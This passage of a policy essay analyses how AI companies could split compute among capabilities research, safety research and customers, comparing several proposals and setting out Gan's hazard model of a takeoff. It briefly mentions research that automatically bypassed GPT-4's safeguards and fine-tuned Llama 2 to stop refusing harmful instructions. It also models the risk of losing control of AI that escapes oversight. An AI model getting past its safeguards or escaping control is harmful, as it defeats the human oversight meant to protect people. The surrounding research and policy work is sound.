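| Larsen and Dean | At most 15% of all compute for capabilities research | Companies, voluntarily at first | January 2027 | 0 | 15 |
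| ptd | 25% of all compute for safety | Companies, voluntarily or under government pressure | At 205 points | 25 | 75 |

Three of the proposals would give safety research the same 25 units, but they allow capabilities research from 5 to 75 units. ptd's commitment wouldn't slow capabilities research if the company took the 20 extra units from its customers. Gan models whether capabilities research or customers should give up the compute.

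Relabelling would also have different effects under each proposal. The company could comply with ptd's commitment by relabelling 20 of its 70 capabilities units as safety research, without changing what any chip did. Under the AI Futures Project's rules, it would still have to move 45 units to customers, however it described its research. Larsen and Dean's cap has no customer minimum, so it depends on auditors to find any capabilities research that the company hides in other categories.

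A rule could combine the advantages of these proposals. For example, with a 15% cap on capabilities research and a 10% minimum for safety, the company would have to double its safety compute and could use up to 75 units for customers and monitoring. It would have less reason to invent safety projects than under a 25% minimum, and it couldn't respond to the cap by selling all the freed compute.

### Compute for researchers outside the companies

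Most of the reserved compute would stay inside the companies, but the AI Futures Project would let a company meet its safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. These now have very little compared with the companies.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, offers safety researchers free compute on a cluster of 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with staff to help them use it. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, the only new outside applicants CAIS accepts are researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so the cluster is equivalent to about 80 H100s. The rough estimate for Anthropic's safety research, equivalent to 48,000 H100s, is about 600 times as large.

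Researchers have still done important work on the cluster. One team found an automatic way to get past the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another spent a few hundred dollars training Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. These projects needed very few chips, along with either access to a finished model or an openly available one that researchers could modify. A few hundred more H100s could support many projects of this size, so an extra chip may do more good at such a cluster than at a company whose safety teams already have thousands.

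Governments own far more compute than CAIS but use most of it for other purposes. In *Advanced AI* (2024), Juijn proposed that the European Union stop trying to train models that could compete with those of the leading US companies. It would instead use its public supercomputers for safety research and for specialised models in fields such as medicine and climate science. Juijn thought that redirecting this compute to interpretability, reliability and evaluation would probably be enough to double the number of projects in those areas.

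At the time, the EU's eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, many of them a generation old. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. By peak speed, the European chips matched about 14,000 H100s. If the EU had given all of them to safety research, that would have been less than a third of the estimate for Anthropic's safety compute in 2026. The EU has invested in more chips since, but so have the companies. The UK's Alignment Project is closer to what Juijn had in mind, because its cloud computing is specifically for alignment research.

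Donations from companies could quickly give outside groups much more compute. A quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025 would equal more than 3,500 CAIS clusters, far more than outside groups could use at first. Even 1% of that amount, about 3,000 H100s, would equal almost 40 clusters. A company would also find it hard to disguise capabilities research as a donation, because the recipients would decide which experiments to run.

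Chips alone wouldn't let outsiders run studies like the one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which also need a company's internal training tasks. Juijn suggested that public researchers work with large open models or get controlled access to closed ones. A company that donates compute would help more if it also gave researchers that kind of access.

### Research bans and the safety work they allow

Some people want to stop dangerous AI research altogether instead of limiting its share of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an agreement to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People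 could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. At the chip speeds used earlier, the lower threshold is about 7,000 H100-hours, or $18,000 of rented compute, and the upper one is about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.8 million. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as many calculations as the upper threshold.

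Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They want the ban to be as narrow as possible, but expect that it may have to be fairly broad within AI research.

Much of today's alignment research would fit under the compute thresholds. Theoretical work needs no training runs, interpretability researchers could keep studying existing models, and teams like Turner and colleagues could train small models without approval. The agreement would require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility, so CAIS would have to put its cluster under inspection. A team with 16 H100s could complete a training run at the lower threshold in about 18 days.

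Safety research that tests new training methods would be harder to do. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models with more than twice the compute of the lower threshold, so a similar experiment would need approval. Inspectors would also check that runs of this size used only approved methods, perhaps from an official list, because an unfamiliar method could be a sign of banned research. But alignment researchers who work on training often try to invent new methods. The coalition could approve these case by case, but it would then have to judge whether each one might also improve capabilities.

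Nobody could legally train a new frontier model to test a safety method at full scale. Scher and colleagues would accept this restriction because they don't think alignment research is advanced enough to make such models safe. They suggest that the coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems over many years and agreed on which methods work. Until then, researchers would have to rely on theory, existing models and smaller experiments.

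The ban might also restrict automated alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that a cautious attempt to automate alignment could succeed, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more likely to be misaligned themselves. Their draft mainly restricts training because they hoped to halt development before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. They say that if such systems already exist, the coalition would have to control their use as well. Companies now use AI for a large part of their research, so an agreement signed today might need those controls. Without an exemption, they would stop alignment teams from using AI systems as researchers.

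The AI Futures Project suggests a much smaller ban on safety research, meant to keep companies from disguising capabilities research as safety work during a waiting period. Companies would have to reserve a minimum amount of compute for published safety research, and could not use any other compute for safety research. Auditors could then treat all unpublished research as capabilities research. But the reserved compute would also limit how much safety research a company could do, so a company that wanted to do more would have to reserve more compute and publish that work too.

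## Whether customers or capabilities research should give up the compute

A company that has to expand its safety research can take the compute from its customers or from its own capabilities research. Gan uses an economic model from October 2026, revised in November, to compare the costs of the two options. The compute should come from customers in the main version of the model, but from capabilities research when the figures are closer to one frontier company's accounts.

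### The model

The model follows one company through a takeoff period, from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, without regulation, this takes 18 months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The company divides its compute among capabilities research (share x), safety research (share s) and customers (share i):

x + s + i = 1

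At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The company's total compute, K, grows at a rate G that doubles it every six months.

Capability rises each month by

F′ = φ(F)·(x·K)^ε

Here x·K is the compute that capabilities research uses. The exponent ε is one half, which gives the square-root rule used earlier. φ(F) describes how productive AI of capability F is as a researcher, and it rises tenfold over the period.

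Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

S′ = σ·y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/5%)

σ is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual 5% share, and y(s) is the speed of learning relative to that. The first ½ is the learning that needs no dedicated compute. The knowledge reduces the danger from every later model:

λ = (h(F) + k(F)·F′)·e^(−S)

λ is the hazard, the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already. h(F) is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. k(F) is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, per unit of capability gained. Slower progress adds months of the first danger and leaves the total of the second unchanged. The factor e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains after safety research, and it halves each time S rises by about 0.69. Adding up λ over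 the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H).

Customers receive services worth

b = e^(−r·t)·√(e^(μF)·i·K)

where t is the time in months, r is a discount rate of 3% a year, and e^(μF) is the quality of the models, which rises tenfold by the end. Because of the square root, each extra chip is worth less to customers than the one before.

The regulator chooses the shares that make H as small as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

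### What each source costs

Suppose the company raises safety research from 5% to 14.8% of its compute and takes all of the increase from customers, whose share drops to 35.2%. This uses up the regulator's service budget. Safety knowledge grows about 36% faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. The company still reaches every level of capability on the original date, because the equation for F′ contains only the share that goes to capabilities research.

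Taking compute from capabilities research instead lowers x, so each further level of capability arrives later. Safety knowledge then has more time to grow before each level, but the company also spends longer at each level with models that might escape its control. Starting from the 14.8% allocation, the benefit of the extra time is more than five times the harm from the longer exposure. A further chip for safety research therefore removes 25% more hazard if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers. This advantage would disappear if a month of safety research added less than about a sixth as much knowledge as Gan assumes, because the harm from the longer exposure would then exceed the benefit of the extra time.

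The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and possibly for more chips. In the main version of the model, the company stops capabilities research when the takeoff ends and can give the chips it used for that research to customers, whose share of compute then jumps from 45% to 95%. In an alternative version, customers can't use those chips, so their share stays at 45%. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety research.

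| | Taken from customers | Taken from capabilities research, customers can use the freed chips | Taken from capabilities research, customers can't use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost, as a share of the takeoff period's total | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Hazard removed per 1% of services lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

The cheaper source is the one that removes more hazard for the same loss of services. Capabilities research is cheaper when

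R_r/c_r > R_c/c_c

where R_r and R_c are the hazard removed with compute from capabilities research and from customers, and c_r and c_c are the services lost. Only c_r depends on how much compute customers will get after the takeoff, so Gan can solve for the customer share at which the two sources cost the same. The answer is 63.5%. If customers will get more than that, finishing late costs them a lot, and they should give up the compute now. If they will get less, capabilities research should give up some too. At the threshold, finishing the takeoff raises the value of customers' services by 34%.

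### Results with a small service budget

The regulator can do better by changing the safety share during the takeoff. Gan searched for the best rule with up to twelve stages, and repeated the search for a world in which full speed carries a 25% risk.

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe if full speed carries a 75% risk | If full speed carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 14.8% for safety, taken from customers | 57.7% | 16.3% |
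| Early safety research, taken from customers | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| Best tested rule that may also cut capabilities research | 50.1–51.0% | 13.4–13.8% |

Better timing gains almost 7 percentage points in the 75% case. Letting the regulator cut capabilities research as well adds less than one percentage point, even if customers can't use the freed chips. The 25% case scales every hazard down by the same factor, so the two columns are not independent tests. In both cases, early safety research removes about 49% of the cumulative hazard.

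The choice of source matters much more if customers can give up more compute. With a service budget of 34.5%, the best rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 36% risk, and cutting capabilities research as well lowers it to 28–34%. With a budget of 69.1%, the risk is 30% if only customers give up compute and 14.5–21% if capabilities research is cut as well. Each further chip is worth more to customers when they have less compute left. Above a budget of about 30%, taking a chip from capabilities research sacrifices less than taking one from customers, even if customers can use all the freed chips.

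### Why the safety research comes early

The best customer-funded rule gives safety research more than a third of all compute at first, then lowers the share in stages to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the end. Progress speeds up so sharply that this halfway point comes in month 15 of 18, so safety research gets extra compute for most of the period. A rule with a single change, which gives safety research 25.8% of compute for about the first 12 months and 5% for the last six, does almost as well, leaving a 52.1% risk.

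Gan derives the timing from the ratio of safety compute to customer compute, s/i. If the regulator is free to adjust both shares and safety research stays equally productive, the best path changes this ratio each month at the proportional rate

−2λ/A − G + 2r − μF′

where A is the hazard still to come. New knowledge protects only against danger that lies ahead, so it loses value as the takeoff goes on, which gives the first term. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and nearly everything learned in the first year arrives in time to help. The terms with G and μ reflect the growing value of customers' compute. A given share buys more chips and runs better models later, so taking it early costs customers less. Only the discount rate favours waiting, and it is small.

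The term with G assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, an assumption questioned earlier. If the part of learning that uses compute instead rose with the square root of the amount, that term would disappear, but the other reasons for starting early would remain.

When the best rules in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cut capabilities research, they mostly do so at the start, because an early cut delays every later level while current models are still fairly safe. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the takeoff. Gan tests this disagreement with a 12-month pause in capabilities research that gives the freed compute to safety research. The best time to pause is the very beginning, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also becomes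 useless by then, the best time moves to month 9, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

Testing a threefold improvement may not be enough. In the same model, AI becomes ten times as productive at capabilities research. If it improved that much at safety research, the case for waiting would be stronger.

### Committing before anyone knows what works

A regulator may have to fix the split of compute before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan tries 13 cases. In some, safety research is much less productive, its knowledge fades as models improve, or danger continues after the takeoff. The regulator has to pick one constant split that stays within the service budget and the deadline in every case.

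If customers can use the freed chips, the chosen split is 50% for capabilities research, 14.5% for safety research and 35.5% for customers. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capabilities, a regulator who knew which case was true would have chosen the same split. If customers can't use the chips, the best commitment is different but comes within 0.15 percentage points of the informed choice. Customers lose the same amount under a given split in all ten cases, so the regulator knows in advance which splits keep that loss acceptable. The safest of these splits hardly depends on how well safety research works.

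Committing early can lose little even when the risk of catastrophe is high. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the chosen split leaves a 97% risk, but knowing this in advance wouldn't have helped, because no other constant split within the budget does better.

Commitment does more harm when safety research is dual-use. In the remaining three cases, a unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capabilities compute, the ratio the AI Futures Project assumed. The takeoff then ends sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could set aside more compute for safety research. Committing without knowing it raises the risk by up to 5.9 percentage points. The faster progress itself raises the risk only from 58.0% to 58.7%.

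These results assume that the regulator can see what the compute is used for. If a company took almost 10% of its compute from customers for safety but secretly used it for capabilities research, that research would speed up by about 9% under the square-root rule. If the compute had come from capabilities research, the same deception would only restore the original pace. Taking compute from customers therefore requires more reliable audits.

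### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The least certain number in the model is σ, the productivity of safety research. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan infers σ from a worked example in which the AI Futures Project put the risk at 75% for a full-speed takeoff and about 40% under a system of risk limits. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. Its 40% also assumed that outside assessors would reward safer designs and better monitoring, but Gan attributes the whole improvement to a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research.

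On this reading, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, including the hazard from models that nobody has built yet. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, early customer-funded research would leave a 58% risk instead of 51%, and if the pause lowered it to 30%, that research would leave 43%. Gan presents all these figures as consequences of the assumed judgments, not as estimates.

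The model also omits any danger after the takeoff. If the final AI model stayed as dangerous as before and only further safety research reduced the hazard, the risk of catastrophe under the 14.5% commitment would be over 99%. The threshold for choosing a source of compute would rise only from 63.5% to 65.8%. The comparison between sources is therefore less sensitive than the catastrophe probabilities to assumptions about how dangerous AI is.

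This result is much less robust to changes in how the company uses its compute. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever customers can do with the freed chips, because losing one percentage point slows a larger programme less. The 73% from Anthropic's 2026 accounts exceeds this threshold, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. But that figure includes safety research and free users, so the true share could be under 64%.

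The finding that taking compute only from customers comes within one point of the best rule is just as sensitive. If the research share is 65% and customers can't use the freed chips, cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by 8.5 points instead of 0.9. The result for a company like Anthropic could therefore differ a lot from the headline figures.

Capabilities research is also the better source of compute if nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The company would then learn little from extra chips, while delaying capabilities research would give all of the safety learning more time. Much the same would be true if the company's safety teams already had more results than they could check.

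In the model, the company's total compute grows at the same rate under every rule. In reality, a company that gave customers little more than half of their usual compute for a year would earn less and might buy fewer chips. Capabilities research would then slow down too, so taking the compute from customers would change the dates.

The model accounts for rivals only through its 12-month deadline, which has no effect on the main results. None of the best rules delays any capability by more than 5.5 months, because the service budget runs out first. The deadline may also be too strict. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than one would expect from its lead.

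When several companies compete, the source of the compute also affects the race. In the companion model of three competing companies, the takeoff lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on research shares. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from racing as before. The same incentive would remain if all the compute for safety research came from customers.

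### Giving the freed compute to customers

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would give customers most of the compute taken from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean's cap and the Institute for Progress's version of pacing would let that compute go to either customers or safety research.

In Gan's model the two uses are far from equal. A short pause in capabilities research saves hazard at the monthly rate

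v = m·A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386. Gan finds that a month's pause saves 0.255 if safety research gets the freed compute, but only 0.117 if safety research keeps its usual 5%. If all compute goes to customers and dedicated safety research stops, the formula gives about 0.057. A delay still helps in that case, because the company learns from the models it already has in use, but most of the possible benefit is lost.

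One version of the model favors giving customers a very large share of compute, but Gan calls the gain spurious. In this version, customers return to 45% of compute after the takeoff. The best two-stage rule then cuts capabilities research to 2% and gives customers 93% from the halfway point, and the risk falls to 38.6%. The slowdown appears to sacrifice little only because customers would get less compute once it ended, and a company that had finished its capabilities research would have no reason to give them less.

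That objection is weaker if companies keep using their chips to pursue superintelligence after AI surpasses top experts. Customers might then really be left with about 45%, which is below the threshold, so capabilities research should give up the compute. But the danger would also continue, and the model's low probabilities would no longer apply.

If safety research achieves nothing, taking compute for it from customers leaves the risk unchanged, as long as none of the work advances capabilities. Taking the compute from capabilities research slows that research and increases the risk, because the company spends longer with dangerous models and learns nothing from the delay. Gan tests a split close to the AI Futures Project's, with 7.7% for capabilities research and 25% for safety research, and finds that it would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research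 achieves nothing. Across ten versions in which safety research does work, such minimum shares lower the probability by 15 to 71 points.
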